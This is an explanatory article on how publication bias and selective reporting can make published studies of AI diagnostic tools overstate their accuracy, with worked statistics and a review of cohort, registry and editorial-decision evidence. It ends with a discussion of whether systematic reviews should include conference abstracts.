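# Publication bias and selective reporting in studies of AI diagnostic tools

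## How a set of published studies can overstate the accuracy of AI diagnostic tools

Publication bias and selective reporting distort scientific evidence. They occur when a study's result affects whether, or in what form, others see it. Both matter for medical tests because doctors and health services judge a test largely by its published studies. They matter especially for artificial intelligence (AI) diagnostic tools, which are software that learns from past cases, such as scans or blood results, to estimate whether a new patient has a condition. Taken together, published studies of these tools can overstate how well they work even when every paper is honest and every calculation is correct.

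### Measuring the accuracy of one tool

A diagnostic accuracy study compares a test's results with the best available determination of who has the disease, which researchers call the reference standard. For a tumour, that might be the pathologist's report after surgery. Suppose an AI tool reads the scans of 200 patients, of whom 50 have the disease according to the reference standard. Each patient then falls into one cell of a two-by-two table:

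| | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| AI flags the patient | 40 | 15 |
| AI clears the patient | 10 | 135 |
| Total | 50 | 150 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative, here 135 of 150, or 90%. Youden's index is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, here 0.70, where 0 means a useless test and 1 a perfect one. The diagnostic odds ratio is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease (40 to 10) divided by the odds in people without it (15 to 135), here 36.

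A single-number summary of accuracy doesn't show which kind of error a test makes. *Binary diagnostic tests*, a chapter of a biostatistics course, points out that a test with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 has a Youden's index of 0.6, and so does a test with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9. A screening programme that aims to miss nobody would prefer the first test.

Most AI tools produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a patient counts as positive. With a lower threshold, the tool in the table might catch 45 of the 50 sick patients but also flag 45 of the 150 healthy ones. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) doesn't depend on that choice. For every threshold, the curve plots sensitivity against the share of healthy people flagged. The area under it equals the chance that the model scores a random patient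 with the disease higher than a random one without it. Fifty sick and 150 healthy patients make 7,500 such pairs, so an AUC of 0.90 means that the model scores the sick patient higher in 6,750 of them. Random guessing would do so in about half.

These figures mean little if they are measured on the same patients the model was trained on. Researchers therefore keep some cases out of training and measure accuracy on this test set. Shen, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *The value of multi-phase CT based intratumor and peritumoral radiomics models*, tried to predict from CT scans whether a benign tumour of the salivary gland had a complete capsule. They trained on 90 patients and tested on 39. Their preferred model had an AUC of 0.942 on the training patients and 0.817 on the test set.

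External validation is a harder check that tests the finished model on patients from a different place or period than those it was built on. Many studies lack it. *Deep learning and hybrid architectures for atypical and complex bone fracture diagnosis* found it in 11 of 40 studies, and *Artificial intelligence optimizes immune rejection prediction and management in heart transplantation* found it in 4 of 16 diagnostic accuracy studies.

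### From single studies to a pooled figure

Chance can considerably affect the results of a study with 50 sick patients, so people turn to systematic reviews, which use a stated method to search for all the studies on a question. Many reviews include a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the studies' results, although Salameh, Bossuyt and colleagues (2020) note in *Preferred reporting items for systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic test accuracy* that a review need not include one. For a diagnostic test, the pooled result is usually a summary estimate of sensitivity and specificity. Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews health evidence, intends its reviews for patients and the public, clinicians, administrators and policy makers. Few of these readers will go back to the original papers, so an inflated summary directly affects decisions about which tools to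 buy and whose scans a machine may clear.

Pooling requires the four counts in each study's two-by-two table, or enough information to reconstruct them. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis* reconstructed missing tables from the sensitivity, the specificity and the make-up of the test population, but many studies had published too little even for that. Such a study can be included in the review and still contribute nothing to the pooled figure.

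Meta-analysis works because studies that come out too high by chance offset those that come out too low, so the average is close to the truth. That requires the low results to be included.

### Where a result can drop out

A hospital team that builds a model, tests it and finds it mediocre may never write the study up. This usually happens because the result contradicts what the investigators expected or because they assume no editor will want it, according to Page, Sterne and colleagues in *ROB-ME*, a tool for judging the risk of bias from evidence missing from a meta-analysis.

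*Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery* found only a handful of studies that openly reported negative or null findings. In *Public Disclosure of Results From Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Research in Health Care*, Maru, Kuwatsuru and colleagues (2025) examined completed AI trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public trial register. Most had disclosed no results within three years, either on the register or in a journal. This shows that many results are missing, but not that the missing results are worse than the published ones.

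Other results are presented at medical meetings as conference abstracts, which are summaries of a few hundred words, and some are never published as full papers. According to *The journey from congress to journal*, only about half of the talks on neuroradiology and breast imaging at the 2019 European Congress of Radiology later became published papers. That figure covers imaging research in general, not only AI.

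Publication bias is the distortion of the published record that occurs when a study's results influence whether or how soon it is published. The best evidence for it comes from research that follows studies forward from ethics committee lists, conference programmes and submissions to regulators. *Investigating and dealing with publication bias and other reporting biases in meta-analyses* (Page, Sterne and colleagues, 2020) summarises this work and reports that, on average, "positive" studies are more likely to be published than null or negative ones. Most of the evidence concerns trials of treatments, but the pattern also appears among diagnostic accuracy studies. Positive studies also tend to be published earlier, so a review in a fast-moving field may include positive results before the negative ones have been published.

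Reviewers can also lose results through their search and inclusion rules. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* searched four large databases but left out conference proceedings, preprint servers, trial registries and anything not in English. *The value of artificial intelligence in ultrasound imaging for predicting molecular subtypes*, a breast cancer meta-analysis, included only published articles and acknowledged that its pooled figures might be too high as a result. Such rules matter more in AI than in most of medicine because computer scientists normally publish their finished work as full, peer-reviewed conference papers, which reviewers who accept only journal articles will exclude.

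Excluding studies inflates the pooled figure only if those studies have weaker results, and that is not a safe assumption. In 1997 researchers compared pairs of treatment trials by the same authors, one published in German and one in English, and found significant results more often in the English ones. In later comparisons, however, English-language trials had slightly smaller effects than trials in other languages.

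Finally, a published paper can overstate accuracy by giving its best result the most prominence. Shen and colleagues built 120 models by combining tumour regions, scan phases and learning algorithms. They tabulate test-set AUCs for 30 of them, which range from 0.414 to 0.817 with a median of 0.68. The abstract presents the 0.817 as the result of the optimal model. The paper also reports the lower figures, and some of the 30 models may really be better than others. But with 39 patients in the test set, chance can strongly affect the AUCs, and a reviewer who copies the headline figure carries any resulting overestimate into the review.

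Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Identification of Key Genes via Integrated Multi-Omics and Machine Learning*, compared 113 machine-learning strategies for diagnosing a rare cancer of the uterus. They chose the one with the highest mean AUC across the training and validation sets. The three validation sets held 13, 6 and 9 samples. Because they used those samples to choose the strategy, its validation accuracy of 92% to 100% is not an independent measure of how well it performs.

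Selective reporting distorts the results of a study when researchers report or feature only some of the models, thresholds, datasets or measures they tried. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores, Machine Learning, and Large Language*, which covers tools for diagnosing appendicitis in children, raises the concern that researchers can emphasise the most favourable metric or data split, not just the most favourable model.

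A wider search may recover studies that are missing because of publication bias, but it won't correct a flattering result that was selectively reported in a study the reviewer already has. The ROB-ME tool is based on a slightly different distinction. It covers studies and results that are missing from a meta-analysis, and its developers refer users to other tools for a result that is included but that the investigators picked from among several analyses.

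### What selection does to the average

Suppose a tool's true sensitivity is 80% and many teams each test it on 50 patients with the disease. Their results will vary by chance, with a standard error (roughly the typical distance between one study's result and the truth) of √(0.80 × 0.20 / 50), or 5.7 percentage points. About two-thirds of the teams will find a sensitivity between 74% and 86%, and about half will find one above 80%.

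If only the results above 80% are published, and the results follow a normal distribution centred on 80%, the published results will average √(2/π), or about 0.80, standard errors above the centre. That is 4.5 points, which gives a published average of about 84.5%. (The normal curve is an approximation. Counting whole patients, so that a study needs at least 41 of 50 correct to be published, gives 85.0%.) The published average is too high even though no team made a mistake and each reported exactly the accuracy it observed.

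With 500 sick patients per study, the standard error falls to 1.8 points, and the same rule gives a published average of about 81.4%. Having ten times as many patients divides the excess by √10, a little over three. Selection distorts small studies most because their results vary widely, so those that meet the threshold can exceed it by a wide margin.

Pooling the published studies does not remove the bias. A reviewer who combined twenty of the published 50-patient studies would have 1,000 sick patients and a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of roughly 82% to 87%, which excludes the true value. Adding more studies selected in the same way would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

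Suppressing every weak result is an extreme case. If half of the studies that found a sensitivity of 80% or less were also published, the published average for the 50-patient studies would be about 81.5%. Real teams also don't know the true sensitivity. They compare their result with a radiologist, a rival tool or what they hoped to find, so what counts as a weak result differs from team to team.

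*Systematic Misestimation of Machine Learning Performance in Neuroimaging Studies of Depression* (2019) drew samples of various sizes from a single dataset and concluded that small test sets may explain many of the highly optimistic published results. A small test set can overstate or understate a model's accuracy, but underestimates are less likely to be published. Selective publication is probably not the only cause. *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (2024) attributes the better results of small studies partly to overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training cases that do not hold for other patients. Reviewers use the term small-study effect for any pattern in which smaller studies report better results than larger ones, whatever the cause.

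### Why AI studies are exposed

The example's figure of 50 patients is realistic. In *Machine Learning for Multi-Omics Characterization of Blood Cancers*, the median study had 287 samples, and eighteen studies had fewer than 100. If a team with 287 patients holds back 30% for testing, its test set has 86 patients. If half of those have the disease, the sensitivity is calculated from 43 people. Collins, Chester-Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology*, observe that the datasets used to train and test predictive AI are often too small, and that researchers rarely justify their size.

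An AI team needs only more computer time to try another model, whereas a drug company that wants a second attempt has to recruit new patients. In radiomics, the field that turns medical images into measurements called features, the standard software typically yields more than 1,000 highly correlated features for each region of a scan (Tao, Tao and colleagues, 2026, *Radiomics in spinal research*). Researchers can feed any subset of those to a dozen or more algorithms.

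Studies of AI diagnostic tools usually use data from patients already on file. All 11 studies in *Diagnostic Performance of Computed Tomography-Based Machine Learning Models*, a review of CT models for masses near the ovary, were retrospective, and six were single-centre studies. Only one of the 40 fracture studies included a prospective validation. A team working from stored scans can run the whole analysis and see the results before deciding whether to report them. If the team doesn't report them, there may be no recruited patients, trial staff or outside funder to ask what happened.

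Outsiders can detect selective reporting by comparing a study's published article with a protocol fixed in advance. In drug research, one comparison of 227 protocols with the resulting articles found that 7% of the planned primary outcomes and 19% of the secondary ones had gone unreported. AI studies seldom allow such a comparison. Collins and colleagues note that no rule currently requires researchers to register a machine-learning prediction study. In *A systematic review of machine learning-based prognostic models for acute pancreatitis*, which covers prognosis rather than diagnosis, 25 of the 30 papers reviewed did not mention whether a protocol existed.

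## Estimating how many studies are missing and whether their results differ

The bias that missing studies introduce into a pooled estimate depends on the share of completed studies that are unpublished (u) and the average accuracy of published studies minus that of unpublished ones (d). The published average exceeds the average of all completed studies by u × d. For example, if 30% of studies are unpublished and their average sensitivity is 5 percentage points lower, the published average overstates sensitivity by 1.5 points. If published and unpublished studies have the same average accuracy, the missing studies make the pooled estimate less precise but don't bias it.

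Researchers can't estimate how many studies are missing, or whether their results differ, from published papers alone. They have to start with a list of studies made before publication and check which ones became papers. Conference programmes suit this best, because abstracts often report the test's accuracy, so researchers can compare the studies that became papers with those that didn't. A trial register shows that a study existed, but few entries include results, so registers can be used to estimate how many studies are missing but rarely whether their results differ. The evidence on AI tools comes almost entirely from registers, while the conference evidence comes from imaging, eye and stroke research in general.

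### From conference abstract to full paper

Cherpak, Korevaar and colleagues, in *Reporting bias in imaging research*, followed up 405 abstracts from the 2011 and 2012 meetings of the Radiological Society of North America that reported the accuracy of a diagnostic test. They searched databases and contacted authors, and found that 287 (71%) had become full papers within five years of submission. Those 287 had a mean Youden's index of 0.76 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.78), compared with 0.72 (0.68 to 0.76) for the other 118.

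The average across all 405 studies is (287 × 0.76 + 118 × 0.72) / 405, or about 0.75, so averaging only the published studies would put the index about 0.01 too high. If sensitivity and specificity shared that excess equally, each would be a little over half a percentage point too high. In the earlier worked example, where no team published a below-average result, the excess was 4.5 points on sensitivity alone.

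Even this small effect is uncertain. The two confidence intervals imply a true difference between about zero and 0.085, and so an overstatement between zero and about 0.025. Cherpak and colleagues got a P value of 0.04 by comparing the two groups without adjusting for other differences between them. They reported it in a 2018 meeting abstract and published the full paper in *Radiology* in 2019. According to Health Imaging's *Researchers ask*, a trade-press account of that paper, the final count was 288 published abstracts, and a logistic regression (a model of how the odds of an outcome change with a study's characteristics) found no association between accuracy and publication.

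The gap of 0.04 comes from a preliminary analysis, and the fuller analysis of the same abstracts didn't support it. A reviewer who had read only the 2018 abstract would have recorded a finding that its authors later dropped, which is relevant to the debate over whether reviews should include abstracts.

Posters did become papers less often than talks, and prospective studies were published less often than others. Cherpak and colleagues called the latter result "perplexing" and suggested that the logistics of prospective data collection may keep some studies from being finished. The missing prospective studies are a problem for reviewers because such studies are already scarce in AI diagnostics.

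The RSNA figures also leave out work that teams never submitted to the meeting or that the society turned down. The 0.01 is therefore an estimate of what disappears between the meeting and the journal, and the total loss could be larger.

Another weakness is that the cohort mixes unrelated tests. A Youden's index of 0.75 might be excellent for a test that detects early pancreatic cancer but disappointing for one that detects a broken wrist. If authors hold back disappointing results, comparing raw accuracy across hundreds of different tests will make that pattern harder to see. A meta-analysis pools studies of one question, where a lower figure is more likely to be disappointing, so d for a particular review could be larger than the RSNA average.

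Treanor and colleagues (2020) avoided some of this problem by classifying abstracts from the same two RSNA meetings by their conclusions. About three-quarters of the abstracts with positive conclusions became full papers, compared with about half of those with neutral conclusions and a third of those with negative ones. Publication rates therefore differed much more by conclusion than by accuracy, although the rate for negative conclusions is based on only a handful of abstracts. Conclusions are also partly a matter of wording. Two teams that find the same sensitivity can describe it as "promising" or as "insufficient", and the team that writes "promising" may be the one that intends to publish.

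### Cohorts that found no link

Other researchers have followed conference abstracts and found that accuracy made no difference to publication. *Time to publication among completed diagnostic accuracy studies* (Korevaar, van Es and colleagues, 2016) describes two such cohorts. In one, a different team followed 160 abstracts of diagnostic accuracy studies in stroke. The median time from presentation to full publication was 16 months, and abstracts with a higher Youden's index were no more likely to be published in full.

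Korevaar and colleagues assembled the other cohort themselves, from the annual meeting of the Association for Research in Vision and Ophthalmology. Of the 24,497 abstracts presented between 2007 and 2010, 399 described diagnostic accuracy studies that met their criteria, and 226 of those (57%) became full papers. The analysis used hazard ratios to compare how quickly studies were published for each one-unit rise in accuracy on a logarithmic scale. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The hazard ratio was 1.09 for sensitivity (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.22), 1.00 for specificity (0.88 to 1.14), 0.91 for AUC (0.75 to 1.09) and 1.01 for the diagnostic odds ratio (0.94 to 1.09).

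These results are evidence against a large effect, but weaker evidence against a small one. Judging by the spread of results in the RSNA cohort, a study of about 400 abstracts would detect a true gap of 0.04 in Youden's index only about 40% of the time, and a cohort of 160 would be unlikely to detect it. Detecting it 80% of the time would take roughly 1,000 abstracts. We would expect several small cohorts to disagree about significance if the true gap were small, but also if it were zero and the 2018 result were due to chance.

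The evidence is clearer for medical research as a whole. *Full publication of results initially presented in abstracts* (Scherer et al., 2018), a Cochrane methodology review, combined studies that had followed 307,028 abstracts from all areas of biomedicine. About 37% became full papers, and abstracts with positive results were about 1.3 times as likely to do so as the rest. The review covers many kinds of research, including drug trials, in which a result is either statistically significant or not. Most diagnostic accuracy studies test no hypothesis and report only estimates of sensitivity and specificity, so there is no P value to discourage researchers from publishing. That may be one reason why the link between positive results and publication is weaker for diagnostic tests.

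The share of abstracts that become papers also varies greatly between fields and meetings. It was 37% in the Cochrane review, 57% in ophthalmology and 71% at RSNA. Cherpak and colleagues thought the high figure for RSNA might reflect the meeting's size and its ability to attract strong research. The 71% figure isn't a reliable guide to the normal rate for imaging, since only about half of the abstracts from the European Congress of Radiology became papers.

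### Weak results that appear later

Korevaar and colleagues also measured how much longer weak results take to be published. They used the diagnostic accuracy studies pooled in 49 systematic reviews from 2011 and 2012. Of the 756 usable studies, 471 gave the date when recruitment ended. The median time from that date to publication was 24 months overall, 22 months for studies with a Youden's index above the median of 0.684, and 27 months for those below it.

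The gap persisted after adjustment for other characteristics, including the journal's impact factor, the number of participants and whether data collection was prospective. The adjusted hazard ratio was 1.09 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.14) for each one-unit rise in the log odds of Youden's index, which is roughly the difference between an index of 0.62 and one of 0.82. At any given moment, a study with the higher index was about 9% more likely to be published next. The association is weak. The rank correlation between accuracy and delay was −0.22, so accuracy explains about 5% of the variation in publication order.

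A repeat of the analysis with 781 imaging studies from reviews published in 2015 gave an even weaker result. The adjusted hazard ratio was again 1.09, but the rank correlation was only −0.11. Studies above the median took 19 months and those below it took 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A publication delay of a few months can matter in a fast-growing field, though it hardly matters in one with twenty years of literature. Suppose the number of completed studies doubles every year and the weaker half appear five months later than the stronger half. On any given day, about 75 weaker studies will be in print for every 100 stronger ones, so the stronger studies make up 57% of the literature instead of 50%. In the 756 studies, the median index was 0.45 in the lower half and 0.83 in the upper half. With that spread, the published average would be almost 0.03 too high. The true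 excess would probably be smaller, because the spread comes from tests of every kind and studies of a single tool would vary less. With the one-month delay found for imaging, the excess would be well under 0.01.

If weak results are published late, pooled accuracy should fall as a literature matures. Korevaar and colleagues checked this in 48 meta-analyses by adding the studies in order of publication. They found 12 statistically significant time trends in sensitivity or specificity, 8 of them in the expected downward direction. But if upward and downward trends were equally likely, 8 or more out of 12 would be downward about one time in five.

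For drug trials, the delays can be much longer. Korevaar and colleagues cite two evaluations, covering 196 trials, in which trials with significant results were published two to three years earlier than the others. In a later evaluation of 785 trials, the median time to publication was 2.1 years for trials with significant results and 3.2 years for the others. In another, of 1,336 published trials, the median was 21 months whether or not the results were significant. Applying the drug-trial figures to diagnostic tests would probably overestimate the problem.

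### Whether authors or editors do the filtering

Knowing whether editors or authors hold back weak results helps a reviewer decide where to look for them. An author can send a rejected manuscript on request, but if the author never wrote up the results, there may be nothing beyond an abstract or a spreadsheet.

Korevaar and colleagues split the delay into two stages. Studies with an above-median Youden's index took a median of 11 months from the end of recruitment to submission, and the rest took 17 months. From submission to publication, the medians were 244 days for the more accurate studies and 235 days for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The journal that eventually published a study therefore didn't cause the delay. Either the authors were slower to write up a weak result, or other journals had rejected it first. These data can't separate the two explanations because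 a published paper gives only the date on which its own journal received it.

In *Association of Accuracy, Conclusions, and Reporting Completeness With Acceptance by Radiology Conferences*, Frank, Fabiano and colleagues (2022) used editorial decisions to study rejections directly. They examined 1,000 abstracts submitted between 2008 and 2018 to two conferences, one on abdominal radiology and one on magnetic resonance imaging, and 1,000 manuscripts submitted in 2017 and 2018 to *Radiology* and the *Journal of Magnetic Resonance Imaging*. All reported the sensitivity and specificity of an imaging test. The analysis adjusted for sample size, study design and several other characteristics.

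The conferences showed no clear preference for abstracts with higher accuracy or positive conclusions. The odds of acceptance for an abstract with a Youden's index above 0.8 were 0.97 times those for one with a lower index (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 1.35). The odds for an abstract with a positive conclusion were 1.21 times those for one with a neutral or negative conclusion (0.75 to 1.90). The upper limit of 1.90 means the study may have been too small to detect a moderate preference for positive conclusions.

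Journals were less likely to accept manuscripts with positive conclusions than other manuscripts (odds ratio 0.45, 0.24 to 0.86). If a journal accepted 20% of its neutral and negative manuscripts, this ratio would imply that it accepted about 10% of the positive ones. Accuracy made no significant difference to acceptance (odds ratio 0.85, 0.56 to 1.29).

These figures don't show that editors prefer negative results, because researchers may send a negative study to a leading journal only when it is unusually strong, for example because it is large or overturns an accepted practice. The adjustment covers some of that, but it can't capture everything that makes a paper persuasive. Two well-known journals also can't represent the hundreds of others that publish diagnostic studies. Still, if editors' decisions were the main reason negative studies go unpublished, that should have been visible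 in these figures.

Few studies with disappointing results reached the editors. Frank and colleagues found positive conclusions in 86.7% of the conference abstracts and 90.2% of the manuscripts they examined. If authors later published three-quarters of the positive abstracts and between a third and a half of the others, in line with the shares that Treanor and colleagues found, the positive share would rise from 87% to between 91% and 94%. Filtering after the conference can't change the mix much when about seven in eight abstracts are already positive. Most imaging tests may do well, or authors may be describing weak results generously or not submitting them. The submission records aren't enough to tell which.

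Korevaar and colleagues cite a systematic review of unpublished conference research in which authors most often gave lack of time as their reason for not publishing. That answer could still reflect bias, since a busy researcher with two half-written papers will probably finish the one with the better result. The evidence points to authors more than editors as the reason studies go unpublished, although nobody has tracked a set of diagnostic studies through every rejection.

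### What registers reveal about prediction models and AI

White, Parsons and colleagues (2024), in *Planned but ever published*, studied clinical prediction models, which use AI or older statistical methods to estimate a patient's risk of having or developing a condition. They searched nearly 90,000 observational studies on ClinicalTrials.gov for terms such as "machine learning", "deep learning" and "risk score", and found 928 that planned to build or test such a model. They then looked for matching papers, using each study's registration number and a tool that links trials to publications.

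White and colleagues found papers for 137 of the 928 registrations. Because many of the studies were recent, they also estimated that 2.8% of studies were published within two years of starting, 12.3% within five years and about 27% within ten. The rates were similar for diagnostic and prognostic studies.

Some of the unpublished studies may be unfinished, so the 73% figure does not show that prediction models go unpublished because they perform badly. Time is counted from the start of each study, which includes the period spent recruiting patients. Only 252 of the registrations (27%) were marked as complete, while 326 were still recruiting and 109 had not begun. About half of the registrations dated from 2020 to 2022.

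At least 115 of the 252 registered studies marked as complete, or 46%, had no matching paper by November 2023. This lower limit assumes that all 137 registrations with a paper were among the 252. Some of the 115 may have been published without quoting a registration number, or published since. White and colleagues suspect that the true rate of non-publication is higher than their estimate, because researchers who register a study in advance are probably more likely to publish than those who don't.

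White and colleagues suggest several reasons why a planned model might never be published. A team may recruit too few patients or run out of money, and only 4.8% of the registered studies had an industry sponsor. Journals may also reject models whose accuracy falls below an arbitrary threshold, and the same group had earlier found suspiciously many published AUCs just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. But the registrations contain no accuracy figures for the missing studies, so White and colleagues couldn't test whether poor performance was a cause.

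*Public Disclosure of Results From Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Research in Health Care* is closer to the subject because it covers only completed AI studies. Of 316 studies completed before 2021, 52 (16.5%) had a journal paper within three years and 22 (7.0%) had posted results on the register. In total, 65 studies (20.6%) had disclosed results in at least one of these ways, and 251 had not. Among trials alone, 30.1% had disclosed results, compared with 60.7% within two years for a large set of cancer trials.

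Diagnostic trials were reported slightly more often than AI research in general. Of 95 completed trials with a diagnostic purpose, 24 (25.3%) had a journal paper within three years and 7 had posted results. Some of these trials were completed as late as 2023, less than three years before the count, so the eventual share will be higher.

The researchers searched six preprint servers, which host papers made public before peer review, and found only 14 preprints linked to registered studies. Six of those had also appeared in journals. Counting the other eight would have raised the disclosure rate across all 842 completed studies from 17.7% to 18.6%. The searches would have missed preprints and journal papers that don't quote a registration number, so some of the apparently missing results may be public but hard to link to a registered study.

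Study size had no consistent effect on publication. Among trials, 30.8% of those with more than 1,000 participants had a journal paper, compared with 17.4% of smaller ones. Among observational studies, the larger ones were less likely to have a paper (7.5%, compared with 10.8%). Most studies of diagnostic AI are observational, so a reviewer can't assume that the missing studies are mainly small.

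### Radiomics papers and the absence of negative results

In *NEgatiVE results in Radiomics research (NEVER)*, Kocak, Bulut and colleagues (2023) reviewed a random sample of 149 radiomics papers from leading clinical radiology journals. They concluded that these journals have a strong bias towards publishing positive results. Nearly half of the papers didn't compare the radiomic method with a non-radiomic one.

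That missing comparison makes the scarcity of negative results less surprising. A model that only has to do better than chance will nearly always succeed, especially when its developers can choose among many candidates, whereas one that has to beat a radiologist or a simple measurement of tumour size can fail. Some of the studies counted as positive might have been negative if they had included such a comparison.

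The sample also can't show that the journals caused the imbalance. It contains only accepted papers, so Kocak and colleagues couldn't separate editorial preference from authors' reluctance to submit weak results. Frank and colleagues studied submissions to two journals, including *Radiology*, one of the most prominent in the field, and their findings suggest that authors play a large part. But they looked at imaging tests of every kind, and editors may treat poor results from a radiomics model differently from poor results from other imaging tests.

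### Setting limits on the bias in AI studies

No cohort appears to have taken conference abstracts about AI diagnostic tools, followed them to publication and compared the accuracy of those that became papers with that of those that didn't. For AI, then, there are rough estimates of u and no direct estimate of d. The best a reviewer can do is to combine the available shares with a range of plausible gaps:

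| Share of studies unpublished | Overstatement of Youden's index if the gap is 0.04 | Overstatement if the gap is 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 29% (RSNA abstracts, after five years) | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 43% (ophthalmology abstracts) | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 79% (registered AI studies, after three years) | 0.03 | 0.08 |

The gap of 0.04 is the preliminary RSNA figure, and 0.10 is an assumption to show the effect of a much stronger bias. If the gap is zero, as the ophthalmology and stroke cohorts suggest, every entry in the table is also zero. The value of u in the bottom row is probably too high, because it counts late papers and papers without a registration number as missing. But it leaves out unregistered studies, which include most retrospective work on stored scans.

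The gap in accuracy between published and unpublished studies may be wider for AI than for imaging in general, since a team can easily abandon a model without anyone noticing. This argument is based on incentives and needs to be tested with data. To detect a gap as small as 0.04, researchers would need about 1,000 abstracts, with the test-set accuracy and number of test patients recorded for each. They would also have to count full conference papers as publications.

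## Deciding whether conference abstracts belong in the review

Reviewers have to decide which studies are eligible before they start searching, usually without knowing how many studies are missing or whether the missing ones had worse results. In AI diagnostics, much of that decision is about conferences. Many reviewers write a rule such as "no conference papers", which can exclude far more than they intend.

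### What "conference paper" can mean

To present at a medical congress, a doctor submits only an abstract. Scherer and Saldanha (2019), in *How should systematic reviewers handle conference abstracts*, point out that most abstracts are not peer reviewed and that authors often rush preliminary analyses to meet the deadline. If a journal article follows, it replaces the abstract as the main report of the study.

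Full conference papers in computer science are peer reviewed and often have no later journal version, so they are equivalent to journal articles for a reviewer's purposes.

A preprint may later become a conference paper, a journal article or neither. In *Diagnostic accuracy*, a guide to searching for studies of medical tests, Dracup (2025) suggests that preprints can make up for slow publication but need to be handled cautiously.

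Common eligibility rules treat these records very differently. (Grey literature is material issued outside the usual journals and books, such as theses, agency reports and conference abstracts.)

| Eligibility rule | Medical abstract | Full conference paper | Preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal articles only | Out | Out | Out |
| No conference papers | Usually out | Out | In |
| Peer-reviewed reports only | Usually out | In | Out |
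| No grey literature | Out | Usually in | Usually out |
| No conference abstracts | Out | In | In |

Limiting a review to journal articles can exclude many studies. *Fairness or Fallacy* (Mudassir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviews bias in AI for disease detection, meaning models that work less well for some groups of patients, not publication bias. It included only peer-reviewed work from journals, conferences and workshops, and excluded grey literature. Its 23 studies were 11 journal articles, 7 conference papers, 3 symposium papers and 2 book chapters, so a journals-only rule would have removed 12 of them.

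That share may not hold for reviews of diagnostic accuracy. Mudassir and colleagues did not pool accuracy figures, and classed 11 of their 23 studies as opinion or personal experience. They also searched the libraries of two computing and engineering societies, IEEE and ACM, where conference papers are common. A reviewer who searches only medical databases will find fewer conference papers, even if the review accepts them.

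One definition of grey literature includes short papers, which many computing conferences peer-review. A team that tests an existing model at its own hospital and finds that it performs poorly may need only a few pages to report this. Excluding short papers could therefore remove some of the results a reviewer most needs.

Other AI reviews have been stricter. The review of point-of-care imaging mentioned earlier excluded conference proceedings and preprint servers, and so lost peer-reviewed papers along with abstracts. The breast ultrasound meta-analysis accepted only "published articles", a term that on its own leaves unclear whether a paper in conference proceedings qualifies.

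Reviewers can avoid the ambiguity by basing eligibility on what a report contains. They can require a description of the patients, the reference standard and the test set, along with enough data to reconstruct the two-by-two table. Full conference papers then have to meet the same conditions as journal articles, and reviewers only need to decide what to do with short abstracts.

Whether or not a review includes conference abstracts, one study can appear as an abstract, a preprint, a conference paper and a journal article, and a reviewer who doesn't link these reports will count the same patients several times. Cochrane's handbook for reviews of treatments advises reviewers to specify in the protocol how they will handle multiple reports of a study (McKenzie, Brennan and colleagues, 2024, *Defining the criteria for including studies and how they will be grouped*).

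### What abstracts can add

Supporters of including abstracts argue that it makes a review more complete, more precise and less prone to publication bias.

Completeness is a strong reason to include conference abstracts in reviews of medical research in general, since most abstracts don't become full papers. Among the cohorts in Scherer's Cochrane review that recorded time to publication, even after ten years 46% of all abstracts had become papers, and 69% of abstracts describing randomised trials had. Scherer and Saldanha also argue that patients who volunteered and took risks are owed a usable result. That applies less to AI studies that use stored scans, because those patients took no new risk.

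Adding the same number of abstracts improves precision more in a small review than in a large one. Suppose 12 full reports and 6 abstracts all have the same number of patients. Including the abstracts makes the confidence interval about 18% narrower, because its width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of studies. Adding 6 abstracts to 585 full reports would narrow it by only about 0.5%.

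Publication bias is a weaker reason to include conference abstracts when the review covers diagnostic tests. Scherer and Saldanha describe two stages at which studies are lost, before they reach a conference and between the conference and the journal. Abstracts can recover only studies lost at the second stage. In the best imaging evidence, the accuracy gap at that stage is between zero and about 0.04 on Youden's index.

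Even if the gap were 0.04, including abstracts would correct only part of the error, because many lack the figures needed for pooling. With that gap, the published papers in the RSNA cohort would overstate the index by about 0.012. If 40% of the unpublished abstracts were usable and typical of the rest, including them would reduce the overstatement to about 0.006. The correction would be smaller if authors with good results wrote fuller abstracts.

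Direct comparisons support the same conclusion, though they come mostly from treatment research. Scherer and Saldanha report that investigators who ran meta-analyses with and without abstracts found conflicting but generally small differences. Adding abstracts sometimes changed whether a result was statistically significant. Some reports in their own Cochrane review were available only as abstracts, and including these changed neither the strength nor the precision of the result.

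According to Dracup, Cochrane's separate handbook for diagnostic reviews notes the lack of evidence on the value of searching grey literature but accepts that such searches could be useful.

### What abstracts cost and what they leave out

Reviewers used to find abstracts by reading conference programmes one by one. Embase, a large medical database, has indexed abstracts from important medical conferences since 2009, which has cut much of that work. Balshem, Stevens and colleagues, in *Finding Grey Literature Evidence and Assessing for Outcome and Analysis Reporting Biases*, a 2013 guide for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), say that searches of databases of meeting reports often return hundreds of records, not thousands. Working out what each abstract describes and whether a full paper exists takes more effort than the search.

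Results can also change between abstract and paper. Balshem and colleagues cite a comparison of 55 abstracts of large cancer trials, presented at a 2000 meeting, with the later papers. Only 34% of the abstracts stated the trial's primary endpoint, the main outcome it was designed to measure, while every paper did. Where the abstract was clear, its conclusion matched the paper's in 91% of cases. But the primary endpoint result differed by more than 5% in 42% of the comparisons.

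An abstract is probably a fair guide to whether a trial favoured the drug, but a meta-analysis uses the numbers, and those often changed between the abstract and the full paper. In an example from diagnostic research, the abstract on the RSNA cohort reported a link between accuracy and publication, but the full paper found none.

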